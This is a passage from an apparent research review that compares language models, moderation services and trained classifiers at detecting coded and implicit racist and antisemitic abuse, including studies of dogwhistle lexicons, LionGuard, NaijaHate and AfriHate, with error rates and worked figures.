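2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotations and news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
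4. Compare the post with the IHRA definition and examples.
5. Judge the author's attitude towards Jews.

The best result, an F1 score of 66%, came from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, using the five-step prompt and the majority answer from 30 classifications of each tweet. The model scored 57% with the definition and examples but without the five steps. Flagging every tweet would have scored 29%.

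More policy text did not always help. Adding the IHRA's examples to the definition lowered the scores of two models. When the researchers removed one step at a time from the five-step prompt, they found that the steps about sarcasm, awareness and the author's attitude mattered most. Most models did slightly better without the step of comparing the post with the definition. Similarly, Hy4 missed more hate against immigrants after Wang and Song gave it a definition that didn't mention immigrants.

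In their audit of reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang found that adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed models' explanations more than it changed their decisions. A moderator who reads only the explanations could therefore think a new policy is working when it has had little effect on decisions.

Some models in the antisemitism test did not always give a usable answer. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 gave no usable answer for about 15% of the tweets, sometimes replying with words such as "Potentially". The smallest Llama model sometimes refused to classify a tweet, but the five-step prompt cut its refusals to 0.07%. On a real site, a post that the model refused to classify would be missed unless the software passed it to a person.

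Patel and colleagues read 260 tweets that all eight models had misclassified. The models often flagged tweets because of offensive language or stereotypes. In one of these, the writer mocked a familiar antisemitic claim by pretending to be shocked that George Soros might not control all Jews. The models also flagged tweets about the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose nickname resembles a slur, and tweets in which a typo had turned "likes" into the same slur. Quotations and news reports accounted for a quarter of the shared errors.

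The study does not report how many of the tweets used coded terms, so the 66% is a score for antisemitism in general. It may understate the models' ability, because the annotators could look at images, links and replies while the models had only the text. It may also overstate their ability, because the researchers designed the five-step prompt on the same tweets they used to test it.

### Reports of antisemitic incidents

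*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reports about incidents. Classifying these reports differs from moderating posts, but many of the incidents involved symbols or allusions. The main collection was 4,410 short descriptions of incidents at US universities, written by the AMCHA Initiative, which tracks antisemitism on campuses. GPT-4o recognised 94% of them as antisemitic without being given any definitions.

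Naming the type of incident was harder. The table gives some of GPT-4o's F1 scores for three prompts, each with an instruction to assume that the incident was antisemitic.

| Type of incident | No extra help | Definitions of the types | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical antisemitic symbols and tropes | 52.6% | 73.2% | 64.8% |
| Genocidal language or imagery | 55.5% | 78.0% | 63.2% |
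| Destruction of Jewish property | 66.8% | 64.7% | 73.6% |
| Suppression of speech or assembly | 62.0% | 49.2% | 65.9% |

Definitions helped most with the two types that often depend on allusions, such as those to conspiracy theories or the Holocaust. This resembles the GPT-3 result, where a definition also helped the model use information it had already learned. But the definition of historical antisemitism mentioned the myth of Jewish control of the media and governments, so it also gave GPT-4o an example of what to look for.

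One report described the words "Ye was Right" chalked on a campus path, a reference to antisemitic remarks by the rapper Kanye West, now known as Ye. The correct label was historical antisemitism, because those remarks drew on old tropes. The model's answer was "denigration" without definitions and included both labels with them. The report had already explained that the words referred to antisemitic comments, and a photograph of the chalk would not have included that explanation.

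The results were much worse on ordinary news. The researchers used keywords about Jews, Israel and Gaza to select 224 articles from five student newspapers, and experts labeled 19 of them as describing an antisemitic incident. GPT-4o flagged 37 articles, 10 of them correctly, which gives a recall of 52.6% and a precision of 27.0%. These figures are rough because there were only 19 such articles, but the recall is still far below the 94% on descriptions written by people who had already decided that the incidents were antisemitic.

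### Disagreement between systems

Results for one language model may not hold for another, even on simple sentences. Fasching and Lelkes had seven systems score the same hateful sentences about 125 groups. For 98 of the groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentences attacking Asian people averaged 0.999 on Mistral's moderation service and 0.627 on Perspective.

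Some of this is only a difference in scale, which a site could correct by changing its threshold. Fasching and Lelkes therefore also examined the systems' yes-or-no decisions. The moderation services from Mistral and OpenAI appeared to use fixed thresholds of about 0.63 and 0.40. The general language models had no fixed threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o labelled nearly every sentence containing the most severe anti-Black slur as hateful, even when they gave it a low score, but sentences about other groups needed higher scores to be labelled hateful.

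The systems agreed most on that slur, with a standard deviation of 0.09. They might disagree more about coded terms, which lack such an obvious signal, but the researchers say that sentences built from templates can't reproduce coded language or new slang.

Among Fasching and Lelkes's harmless sentences, positive statements about white nationalists scored above 0.99 on Mistral's service and averaged 0.02 on OpenAI's. Fasching and Lelkes conclude that Mistral's service relies heavily on which group a sentence mentions, while OpenAI's relies more on tone. If so, a code word that hides the group should affect Mistral's service more, and OpenAI's should have more trouble with a politely worded attack. Nobody has tested this prediction, but anyone with a list of coded terms and access to both services could.

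### Replies to coded prompts

Coded terms can also affect what a language model writes. In *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) put terms from the glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues into 50 prompt templates, such as a request to join an online discussion about the term. They also filled the same templates with openly offensive words. Across ten models, 16.70% of replies to dogwhistle prompts were harmful, compared with 3.83% of replies to openly offensive prompts.

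The fourfold difference comes partly from how the researchers scored the replies. A reply to a dogwhistle prompt that looked harmless still counted as harmful if it supported the hidden meaning, while a reply to an offensive prompt counted only if it was openly harmful. Most of the harmful replies to dogwhistle prompts were harmful only in this implicit way, so using one rule for both kinds of prompt might have produced a much smaller difference.

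The experiment doesn't measure detection either, because a model can write a cheerful reply about a coded term whether or not it recognises the code. Liu and colleagues found that the larger of two Llama models produced more harmful replies to dogwhistles than the smaller one, and suggest that it may have understood the hidden meanings better. If they are right, a high rate of harmful replies could indicate that a model recognises the codes.

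### How current the results are

Even the recently published studies tested models that developers have since replaced with stronger ones. Chance and Chang published their audit in November 2026 but tested GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Halevy and colleagues also relied on GPT-4o. In the two studies of extremist words and antisemitic tweets, the best scores came from Llama models that are equally out of date. The study of replies used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others.

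The tests of newer models do not show how often the best models of late 2026 miss racial abuse that uses coded terms. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* tested GPT-5.1 but did not count coded tweets separately, and the HateCheck sentences that Wang and Song gave to current Chinese models contained no coded terms.

Some of the failures have probably become less common. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones at picking out extremist words, and explanations of well-known codes are easy to find online, so a current model is likely to define "skypes" or "cosmopolitan" correctly more often than GPT-3 did. Errors in applying a policy may last longer, since the models that flagged the joke about Soros already had information about antisemitic conspiracy theories.

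More training text can't help with a code that people invent after training ends. A model with web access could look the word up if someone had already explained it online, but Halevy and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-4o without web search. Otherwise, the model has to get the meaning from the prompt. Ten example posts were enough for Llama 3.3 to define most of the forum words correctly, but the researchers had already chosen those words and found posts that used them.

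## Training experiments: whether specialised data close the gap

When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, people began blaming China for it in words that older abuse datasets did not contain, such as "wuhanvirus". *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2022) used the pandemic to test how well a classifier trained on older abuse handles a new kind of abuse, and how many new examples it needs.

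Nejadgholi and colleagues trained their general classifier on 43,737 Wikipedia comments written before the COVID-19 pandemic. They tested it on two sets of tweets about the virus, one from *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues, 2020) and the other from the COVID-HATE collection in *Racism is a Virus* (He, Ziems and colleagues, 2020). The two sets have similar vocabulary but differ in how open the abuse is. Nejadgholi and colleagues counted a hostile tweet as explicit if a reader who knew nothing about the pandemic could recognise it as hostile from the swearing, insults or rudeness. Of the hostile tweets they checked, 8% were explicit in the first set, compared with 85% in the second.

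They also trained classifiers on the pandemic tweets. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the reported precision and recall, and from the share of hostile tweets in each test set.

| Training data | Implicit set: F1 | Missed | False alarms | Explicit set: F1 | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43,737 Wikipedia comments | 0.27 | 79% | 8% | 0.69 | 22% | 38% |
| 16,000 tweets from the implicit set | 0.74 | 27% | 7% | 0.66 | 42% | 13% |
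| 2,319 tweets from the explicit set | 0.62 | 34% | 11% | – | – | – |

The contrast between 0.27 and 0.69 exaggerates how much worse the general classifier was at detecting implicit abuse. Hostile tweets made up 19% of the implicit test set and 43% of the explicit one, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.32 on the first and 0.60 on the second. The AUC, which does not depend on that mix, was 0.64 on the implicit set and 0.74 on the explicit one, so the classifier was worse at implicit abuse but not especially good at explicit abuse either.

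The gain from specialised data is more convincing. Training on the implicit set cut the share of abuse missed there from 79% to 27% without adding false alarms, which a site could not achieve by lowering its threshold. Part of the gain came from using training and test tweets from the same collection, labelled by the same annotators. But even a classifier trained on the 2,319 COVID-HATE tweets, which contained the vocabulary of the pandemic but mostly explicit forms of abuse, did far better on the implicit set than one trained on 43,737 Wikipedia comments.

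### Choosing which tweets to add

A site that already has a general classifier would probably want to add new examples without losing its existing performance. The simplest approach is to add all 16,000 tweets to the Wikipedia comments. This raised F1 on the implicit set from 0.27 to 0.58 but lowered it on the original Wikipedia test from 0.82 to 0.78. The combined classifier also did worse on the implicit set than the one trained on the tweets alone.

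Nejadgholi and colleagues partly attribute the loss of precision after adding such tweets to conflicting labels. A rude tweet that doesn't attack East Asians is labelled harmless in the tweet collection, but a similar comment is labelled toxic in the Wikipedia data.

They wanted to add only the tweets that would teach the classifier something new. A common method is to pick the texts it is least confident about, but they found that its confidence was about the same for implicit and explicit abuse. They therefore devised a measure called the degree of explicitness. It uses the vectors by which the language model inside the classifier represents each text. For a candidate tweet, the program averages its vector with those of two randomly chosen explicit anti-Asian tweets:

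*v* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*_candidate) / 3

The program then takes 2,000 random tweets and checks whether moving each tweet's vector slightly in the direction *v* raises the classifier's score for abuse. The result is the share of tweets whose score rises, so 1,900 tweets would give 0.95. The program repeats this with other explicit tweets and averages the results. The average stays near 1 if the candidate is explicit, because *v* still points in a direction that the classifier already associates with abuse, whereas an implicit candidate pulls *v* away from that direction and lowers the average.

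The researchers ranked the 16,000 tweets this way and added those with the lowest values. They tried between 1,000 and 6,000 tweets, and did the same with the tweets that the classifier was least confident about. These are the best results for each method:

| Tweets added to the Wikipedia comments | F1, implicit set | F1, explicit set | F1, Wikipedia test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
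| 4,000 with the lowest confidence | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 3,000 with the lowest explicitness | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| All 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Training on 3,000 well-chosen tweets worked slightly better than training on all 16,000, and the classifier kept its original ability. The score of 0.61 is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the number of tweets by checking results on the test set. Choosing the tweets required no labels, but someone had to label the 3,000 before training.

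The experiment also needed a suitable pool of posts to choose from. Vidgen and colleagues had collected the pool with hashtags about East Asia and the coronavirus, so they already knew what the new abuse would be about. "Wuhanvirus" also names a Chinese city, so it doesn't hide its target as "googles" does. The experiment is therefore better evidence about implicit abuse on a new topic than about coded words.

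### Criticism of China or hostility to Chinese people

The F1 scores also depend on how annotators distinguish abuse from political criticism. Vidgen and colleagues labelled a tweet as criticism if it judged an East Asian government or other entity negatively without being abusive, as in "the CCP hid information relevant to coronavirus" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). They labelled "It's just like the CCP to hide information relevant to coronavirus" as hostility because it turns a claim about one event into a remark about character.

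Annotators found this distinction hard, despite at least four weeks of training on an earlier project. Two people labelled each of the 20,000 tweets, and one of two experts settled the 22% on which they disagreed. In 347 cases the expert chose a category that neither annotator had picked, and about two fifths of those choices were criticism. Nejadgholi and colleagues treated criticism as harmless, so a classifier trained on these labels has to reproduce a distinction that trained people often missed.

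*Speech Detection Task Against Asian Hate* (2022) used a different definition of hate, counting a tweet as hateful if it suggested, even implicitly, that the virus had originated in China. Under that rule, a classifier could be marked wrong for not flagging a neutral remark about the first cases in Wuhan. A filter that followed the rule would remove a good deal of ordinary discussion, which Vidgen and colleagues created their criticism category to prevent.

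Their collection has another limitation for the study of codes. They worried that annotators would label a tweet as prejudiced just because of its hashtags, so they replaced the 1,000 most common hashtags with general topics, such as "#EASTASIAVIRUS", and all the others with "#HASHTAG". This made annotators read the rest of the tweet, but it also hid any code word that appeared only as a rare hashtag.

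### A classifier for Singapore

Specialised data can come from one community instead of one topic. Foo and Khoo, who work for Singapore's government technology agency, built the LionGuard classifier from comments on HardwareZone, a local forum, and Singaporean sections of Reddit. They collected 8.9 million comments from 2020 to 2023. Few were unsafe, so they drew 69,000 from threads that discussed controversial topics or contained listed words such as "ceca", a trade agreement's name that became a slur for Indians. They drew another 69,000 from the rest.

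Three language models, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, labelled the 138,000 comments. Their prompt included a short glossary of local slang, which defined "ceca" as a usually derogatory term for people from India. One of the sample comments in the prompt used the word and was labelled "hateful". People who knew the word had therefore supplied its meaning to the language models, and LionGuard learned from the resulting labels rather than having to work out the code from raw text.

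Only 537 comments, 0.4% of the total, received the label "hateful". A single classifier could have neglected such a small group without losing much accuracy, so Foo and Khoo trained a separate one for each type of unsafe text. They compared LionGuard with three general systems by the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to average precision:

| System | Any unsafe text | Hateful text |
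|---|---|---|
| LionGuard | 0.819 | 0.480 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.675 | 0.228 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.212 |
| Llama Guard | 0.459 | 0.190 |

Foo and Khoo describe the improvement as 14% for unsafe text overall and up to 51% for individual categories, but these are differences in percentage points. The 51-point figure appears to be LionGuard's lead over Llama Guard on violent text, where Llama Guard scored almost zero. On hateful text, the category most relevant here, LionGuard led the best general system by 25 points.

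The three language models that labelled the training comments also labelled the test comments. If they consistently misread a term, LionGuard would have learned the error in training and gained points for repeating it in the test, while a general system that read the term correctly would have lost points. The general systems also had to match definitions they were not built for. The table therefore shows each system's agreement with the three language models, and it probably overstates LionGuard's real advantage.

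Foo and Khoo checked the labels against people's judgments by having 95 crowd workers label 11,997 of the comments, with three workers per comment. The workers all agreed on whether a comment was hateful 71% of the time. When the workers agreed with one another and the language models did too, the two groups gave the same label in 98.3% of cases. This is weak evidence that the models' labels are accurate, because hateful comments were so rare that a labeller who never marked any as hateful would also have matched the workers nearly every time. Also, 89% of the workers were Chinese and only 3% were Indian, so the check gives little evidence of how the people "ceca" is used against would label it.

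LionGuard caught a comment that mocked "CECA dogs", which all three general systems missed, even though "dogs" is an open insult. But it missed a comment that called Malaysians and other permanent residents "leeches" for rejecting citizenship. OpenAI's service and Llama Guard both caught it. Foo and Khoo suggest that general systems do better when the offensive words are ordinary English. Replacing a general system with a local one therefore risks missing abuse that the general system would catch, though two hand-picked comments can't show how often this happens.

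With a threshold of 0.5, LionGuard caught 81% of the unsafe comments and OpenAI's service caught 56%. LionGuard also wrongly flagged more harmless comments, about 48 for every 100 unsafe comments in the test, compared with about 20 for OpenAI's service. This may be partly because the labelling prompt instructed the language models to label a comment as toxic if there was a 50% chance that it was. Foo and Khoo don't report how often LionGuard flagged comments about the trade agreement itself.

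Local examples weren't enough on their own. LionGuard is a simple classifier that works on vectors from a separate language model, and Foo and Khoo tested several of these models with the same labelled comments. The score for hateful text was 0.480 with the best model, a large general one, but only 0.121 with a model trained on Singlish and 0.065 with one trained on offensive Reddit posts.

### The second LionGuard

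*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that needed far fewer examples. The researchers trained it on 26,207 texts, including 20,333 local comments. Three newer language models, chosen because their judgments best matched those of six people, supplied the labels. The Singapore government now uses the classifier to screen chatbot inputs and outputs.

Tan and colleagues also tested how much the local data contributed, using the same classifier design each time. Trained only on local comments, the classifier had an average F1 of 80.3%. Trained only on public English datasets, it scored 45.3%, and with both it scored 81.5%. They conclude that local data mattered most. That is likely, but the comparison may have favoured the local data. The public datasets in the final version consist of chatbot prompts, posts from Reddit forums on suicide and depression and for teenagers,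 and titles of pornographic videos. If the researchers used the same datasets in this test, the classifier trained only on public data had little general racial abuse to learn from. They had tried adding HateXplain, which does contain such abuse, but dropped it because it lowered the scores.

The newer tests were unkind to the first LionGuard. These are F1 scores on three sets of Singlish text:

| Test | First LionGuard | OpenAI's service | LionGuard 2 |
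|---|---|---|---|
| RabakBench | 58.4% | 64.0% | 88.1% |
| SGHateCheck | 45.5% | 89.6% | 98.8% |
| SGToxicGuard | 24.2% | 77.3% | 99.7% |

The first LionGuard beat OpenAI's service on forum comments but lost to it on three other test sets. LionGuard had been trained on forum comments, whereas SGHateCheck, one of the three sets, consists of short test cases like those in HateCheck. The threshold of 0.5 used for all the systems may also have suited LionGuard badly. Still, a site that chose LionGuard for its results on forum comments could have been disappointed once the style of the posts changed.

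LionGuard 2's lead is also smaller for hate than for unsafe text in general. In RabakBench's hate category, it had an F1 of 72.6%, compared with 71.2% for Amazon's general service. In the corresponding category of BeaverTails, a general English test, LionGuard 2 scored 39.5% and Amazon's service 58.1%. Some of LionGuard 2's developers also created RabakBench and used the same definitions of harm for both, which would tend to favour their classifier.

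Adding machine-translated training data made performance on Tamil worse. A version trained on Singlish alone had an F1 of 50.9% on Tamil text in RabakBench, but this fell to 23.1% after the researchers added comments that GPT-4o mini had translated into Malay and Tamil. They suspect that the translations had lost the abuse or got its meaning wrong. A coded term would be particularly easy to lose, because a literal translation might mean nothing to a Tamil reader.

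### Nigerian tweets

The Singapore experiments used selected comments or test sentences, but *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on 29,999 randomly sampled Nigerian tweets, of which 49 were hateful. The four annotators came from Nigeria's four largest ethnic groups, one from each, and three of them labelled each tweet.

The researchers first labelled 1,607 training tweets, found mostly using the names of communities and words associated with hate. They trained a classifier on these tweets and ran it on 100 million others. Then they labelled 100 tweets from the top-scoring tenth, added them to the training data and trained the classifier again. After 25 rounds, they had 4,012 training tweets.

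The clearest comparison uses XLM-T, a language model trained on tweets in many languages. The researchers trained it on four datasets in turn and measured its average precision on the random tweets. A random ranking would give about 0.16%.

| Training data for XLM-T | Average precision |
|---|---|
| HateXplain, American posts | 0.6% |
| Nigerian tweets about protests and the 2023 election | 1.9% |
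| Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen | 3.3% |
| NaijaHate | 22.5% |

The choice of language model mattered too. The best model reached 34.0% with the same 4,012 tweets, compared with 4.3% for Perspective and 3.1% for GPT-3.5, which was given no examples. The test included only 49 hateful tweets, so these figures are rough, but the gap is much larger than the margins of error.

Two of the weak datasets were also Nigerian, so data from the right country aren't necessarily enough. The herdsmen dataset covers only hate against the Fulani. In Nigeria "herdsmen" refers exclusively to Fulani herders, so a writer can attack the ethnic group by naming an occupation. A classifier trained on this dataset may learn this usage, but it did poorly on other kinds of hate, such as misogyny. This fits the earlier experiments, in which classifiers trained on hate against one group missed much of the hate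 against others.

The repeated rounds of labelling made the data more varied. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the keyword sample contained no word from the researchers' lists, compared with 72.5% of those found in the later rounds and about 94% of those in the random sample. Classifiers trained on the later tweets did better when the number of tweets and the share of hateful ones were held equal. But like the pool of tweets that Rahman and colleagues labelled, these rounds would usually have missed codes that the classifier had never seen.

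Local data can also prevent some false alarms. Unlike the version trained on NaijaHate, the version trained on American posts gave very high scores to a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you", because one word in it is spelled like an English slur for Jews.

Even the specialised classifiers were too unreliable to remove tweets automatically. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which both precision and recall exceeded 50%. Moderators who read the top-scoring 1% of tweets, about 9,200 a day, would find 60% of all hateful tweets. Reading ten times as many would raise that only to 76%, because the remaining hateful tweets had scores similar to those of ordinary tweets.

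### How many examples are enough

Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025), in *AfriHate*, collected tweets in 15 African languages and had native speakers label them as hateful, abusive or neutral. Double meanings made it harder to collect Hausa tweets by keyword. "Aboki", for instance, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Most of the tweets in the first Hausa sample were neutral, so the researchers had annotators pick out likely abuse before the main labelling.

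They trained one model on each language separately and on all 15 together, and compared it with GPT-4o, which got 20 labelled examples in its prompt. These are the F1 scores for hateful tweets in some of the languages:

| Language | Hateful tweets in the data | Trained on that language | Trained on all 15 | GPT-4o with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 82.6% | 85.0% | 64.4% |
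| Somali | 388 | 30.8% | 32.9% | 44.9% |
| Xhosa | 210 | 66.2% | 72.0% | 38.5% |
| Yoruba | 150 | 6.9% | 11.8% | 53.0% |
| Zulu | 147 | 68.8% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

Models trained separately on each language detected hate well in Zulu but hardly at all in Yoruba, although the two languages had almost the same number of hateful tweets. Evidently, no single number of examples is enough for every language. Perhaps the Zulu tweets relied on a few recurring words, which would be easier to learn, but the researchers did not test this. The scores for the smallest groups are also rough, because their few hateful tweets had to be split between training and testing.

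Adding training tweets in other languages raised scores by nearly 11 points for Zulu and almost six for Xhosa. GPT-4o did better than the trained models in Yoruba and Somali, where they had failed, and worse in the other three languages. A newer language model might well change that comparison, but measuring its errors would still require labels from native speakers. Muhammad and colleagues warn against using models built on their data to remove posts without human review.

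### Finding abuse that is already in the data

A site's training data may already contain examples of a code that are mislabelled because most of the annotators didn't know the code. Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, looked for a way to find such posts without relabelling everything.

Researchers took about 3,000 posts from SBIC that annotators had judged offensive to a group, but that Perspective scored no higher on average than random Reddit posts. They trained a BERT classifier on 2,000 of these veiled posts, 2,000 openly offensive posts and 8,000 harmless ones. To imitate Perspective's mistakes, they labelled the veiled posts as harmless. In a test, the classifier caught 97.2% of the openly offensive posts but only 1.2% of the veiled ones.

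To find the wrong labels, they used 100 other veiled posts as probes. A post's gradient is the list of numbers that determines how training on it changes the model's weights. Han and Tsvetkov compared the gradient for each training post with the gradient for each probe, using the wrong label "harmless" for the probe:

influence = sum over training stages of [gradient for the training post · gradient for the probe]

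The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. A large positive total means that training on the post also raises the probability the model assigns to the probe being harmless. Such a post is a likely source of the mistake, and its label may be wrong.

Of the 2,000 most influential posts labelled harmless, 961 were veiled abuse, compared with about 400 expected in a random selection. The method found about as many with 20 probes as with 100. Han and Tsvetkov then tried restoring the correct labels, as if people had rechecked all 2,000 posts, and separately tried changing every label to offensive.

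| Training labels | Veiled abuse missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with all veiled posts wrong | 98.8% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 posts rechecked | 62.5% | 2.4% |
| 2,000 posts changed to offensive | 48.9% | 12.4% |
| All labels correct | 24.0% | 5.2% |

Changing all the labels saved work, but it meant training the classifier on more than 1,000 harmless posts labelled as offensive, so false alarms rose. Rechecking the labels was more sensible, although the classifier still missed most of the veiled abuse. It missed about a quarter of that abuse even when every label was correct.

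The method would probably find fewer errors in real data, because Han and Tsvetkov had made a fifth of the posts labelled harmless abusive, and hate is far rarer than that in ordinary traffic. Much of the veiled abuse consisted of jokes and stereotypes. The method can find attacks on groups that the probes don't mention, as when a probe about women led to a training post about gay people. But it can only find a code that appears in the training data, and the people who recheck the posts have to recognise it.

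### What the gains would mean on a real site

The benefits and drawbacks are easier to compare on a realistic mix of posts. Suppose a site receives 100,000 posts, 700 of them implicit abuse, and the error rates from the experiments stay the same.

| Classifier | Human labels for the new abuse | Abusive posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wikipedia comments | None | 147 | about 7,700 |
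| Trained on tweets about East Asia | 16,000 | 511 | about 6,600 |
| Imitating Perspective | None | 8 | about 400 |
| Imitating Perspective, 2,000 labels rechecked | 2,100 | 263 | about 2,400 |
| Imitating Perspective, 2,000 labels changed unchecked | 100 | 358 | about 12,300 |

The first two rows come from different posts than the last three, so the table can't show which method is best. It does show that specialised training can more than triple the amount of abuse caught without causing more false alarms, and that a quick repair can wrongly flag a great many harmless posts. In every row, more than nine out of ten flagged posts are harmless. A site could use any of these classifiers to decide which posts moderators should read first, but none is accurate enough to delete posts.

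LionGuard's 138,000 labels don't fully fit this comparison because language models produced them. Such labels cost little, but they depend on a prompt written by people who know the local slang.

### Codes that appear later

None of these experiments directly tested whether a classifier can recognise a coded term that was absent from its training data. An experiment could do this by removing every post containing "ceca" from the training data, then adding them back 10 or 100 at a time and retraining each time, to see when the classifier begins to detect the posts still held out. It would also need to include comments that use "ceca" to mean the trade agreement, to check that the classifier doesn't flag every use of the word.

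Existing results give little reason to expect a classifier to do well on a new code without training examples of it. The classifier trained on mostly implicit tweets about East Asia missed 42% of the hateful tweets in COVID-HATE, even though they came from the same period as its training data and shared much of the same vocabulary. A new code would give it fewer familiar cues, unless the rest of the post was openly hostile.

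Foo and Khoo expected LionGuard to become less effective as Singlish changed. Their remedy was to update the prompt and label new comments. Tan and colleagues can retrain LionGuard 2 in under two minutes on an ordinary processor, but someone still has to notice new terms, explain them in the prompt and find comments that use them.

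## Lexicon studies: listing coded terms and finding new ones

A lexicon is a maintained list of terms with their abusive senses and, ideally, their harmless ones. It lets people who know a code pass that knowledge on to moderators, annotators and software. A site can use it to flag posts directly, choose posts for people to label, or supply definitions to a model.

### Flagging every match

The simplest program flags any post that contains a listed word. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) describes this as the earliest method for Chinese comments and mentions an open list of 14,000 entries. Matching takes little computation, and a moderator can add a new word in seconds. But matching can't separate coded uses of a word from ordinary ones, as Facebook's ban on "kalar" showed.

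Suppose a coded term occurs in 10,000 posts, of which 3% are abusive. Matching the word catches all 300 abusive posts, but it also flags the 9,700 harmless ones. A site could then have a model decide whether each matched post is abusive. The table assumes this model has a recall of 80%.

| Method | Abusive posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 300 | 9,700 | 3% |
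| Second step, 5% false-alarm rate | 240 | 485 | 33% |
| Second step, 1% false-alarm rate | 240 | 97 | 71% |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the second step misses 60 abusive posts and leaves more than 9,000 harmless ones unflagged. Two out of three flagged posts are still harmless. Better recall wouldn't help much, since even a model that caught all 300 abusive posts would have a precision of only 38%.

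Precision also depends on how often a term is used abusively. If only 0.3% of the posts were abusive, the model with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 24 abusive posts and wrongly flag about 500 others, for a precision below 5%. The same model might work well for forum slang that is usually abusive and be useless for "bankers". Matching only finds posts that contain a listed term, so the recall figures don't account for codes missing from the list.

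### Telling coded uses from ordinary ones

To build *Silent Signals*, a dataset of dogwhistles in real use, Kruk and colleagues first searched US congressional speeches and Reddit comments from 45 controversial forums for terms from the Mendelsohn glossary. They found about 7.1 million passages, too many to sort by hand, so they used a language model to sort them.

The researchers used GPT-4 to do the sorting. Each prompt gave a term's hidden meaning and a set of passages. GPT-4's answers varied between runs, so the researchers ran each prompt three times and kept a passage only if all three answers matched. In the initial test, on 124 hand-labelled passages containing 13 terms, precision for coded uses was 95.7%.

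They then ran the method on about 100,000 of the 7.1 million passages. This produced 16,550 examples of 298 dogwhistles, with about four fifths of the examples coming from Reddit. The researchers checked 400 examples by hand and found a precision of only 85.3%. At that rate, about 2,400 examples in the dataset are wrong. The initial test covered few terms, and coded uses may also have been rarer in the larger sample, which would lower precision.

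Some of the errors came from meanings missing from the glossary. It defines "terrorist" as a dogwhistle against Muslims, but some Reddit users applied the word to liberals who supported LGBTQ+ rights. Counting new meanings like this as correct raises the precision to 89.4%.

Most of the remaining errors were passages that referred to the coded meaning without attacking anyone. In one from 2001, Representative Cynthia McKinney told Congress that Muslims feared the US campaign against terrorism would become a war against Islam. A site that removed every passage GPT-4 marked as coded would also remove some criticism of racism.

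Discarding inconsistent answers makes sense when collecting training examples, because missing some does little harm. It is less suitable for moderation, where a discarded passage could be abuse that stays online. Kruk and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up recall for precision.

GPT-4 did much worse at identifying dogwhistles without a glossary. Given only a definition of a dogwhistle, it correctly judged whether one was present in 85.0% of 100 sentences, but its accuracy fell to 59.8% when it also had to pick out the term. It often flagged a provocative sentence but picked the wrong words as the dogwhistle. The tests with and without a glossary used different passages and measures, so they don't show exactly how much the glossary helped.

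### Adding a lexicon to a classifier

A lexicon can also become part of a classifier. Chinese researchers tried this with a lexicon of 1,032 insults. When a piece of text belonged to a listed term, they added a second vector to the one that already represented it, with a different vector for each category, such as racism or sexism:

new vector = text vector + λ · category vector

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much influence the lexicon has. The researchers trained three models with and without the lexicon, and averaged the results of five runs. One task was to decide whether a comment was toxic. Another was to decide whether hate was explicit, implicit or merely reported by the writer. These are the F1 scores:

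| Model | Toxic or not: without lexicon | With lexicon | Type of expression: without lexicon | With lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, an older design | 72.9% | 74.9% | 48.0% | 53.5% |
| BERT | 79.7% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, a later version of BERT | 80.3% | 80.6% | 55.8% | 56.8% |

The lexicon clearly helped the weakest model. For BERT and RoBERTa, the improvement in detecting toxic comments was about the size of the usual variation between runs. Even this small gain may be overstated, because the researchers had added insults to the lexicon while labelling the same collection of comments. On a real site, some terms would be missing from the list.

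Bai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Chinese Hate Speech Understanding*, tried to avoid this problem by testing their lexicon on two other datasets. The lexicon has 830 entries, according to *AEGIS* (2026), and each entry lists the groups a term usually attacks and explains how the term works. One entry is the Chinese character for "silence", which combines the characters for "black" and "dog" and is used as an insult to Black people. A model that has only the dictionary meaning is unlikely to recognize the insult. Bai and colleagues trained a model in two stages to incorporate the lexicon's information, and report that this significantly improved detection.

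Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penetrating Linguistic Disguises*, also used a lexicon to link Chinese slang to its hateful meaning. Their system had to extract the exact words for the target and the claim made about it, name the group, and decide whether the claim was hateful. It scored an F1 of 30.09% under strict matching, 5.82% above the best language model trained for the task. But the system also used a new method of labelling words, so the lexicon can't be credited with the whole improvement.

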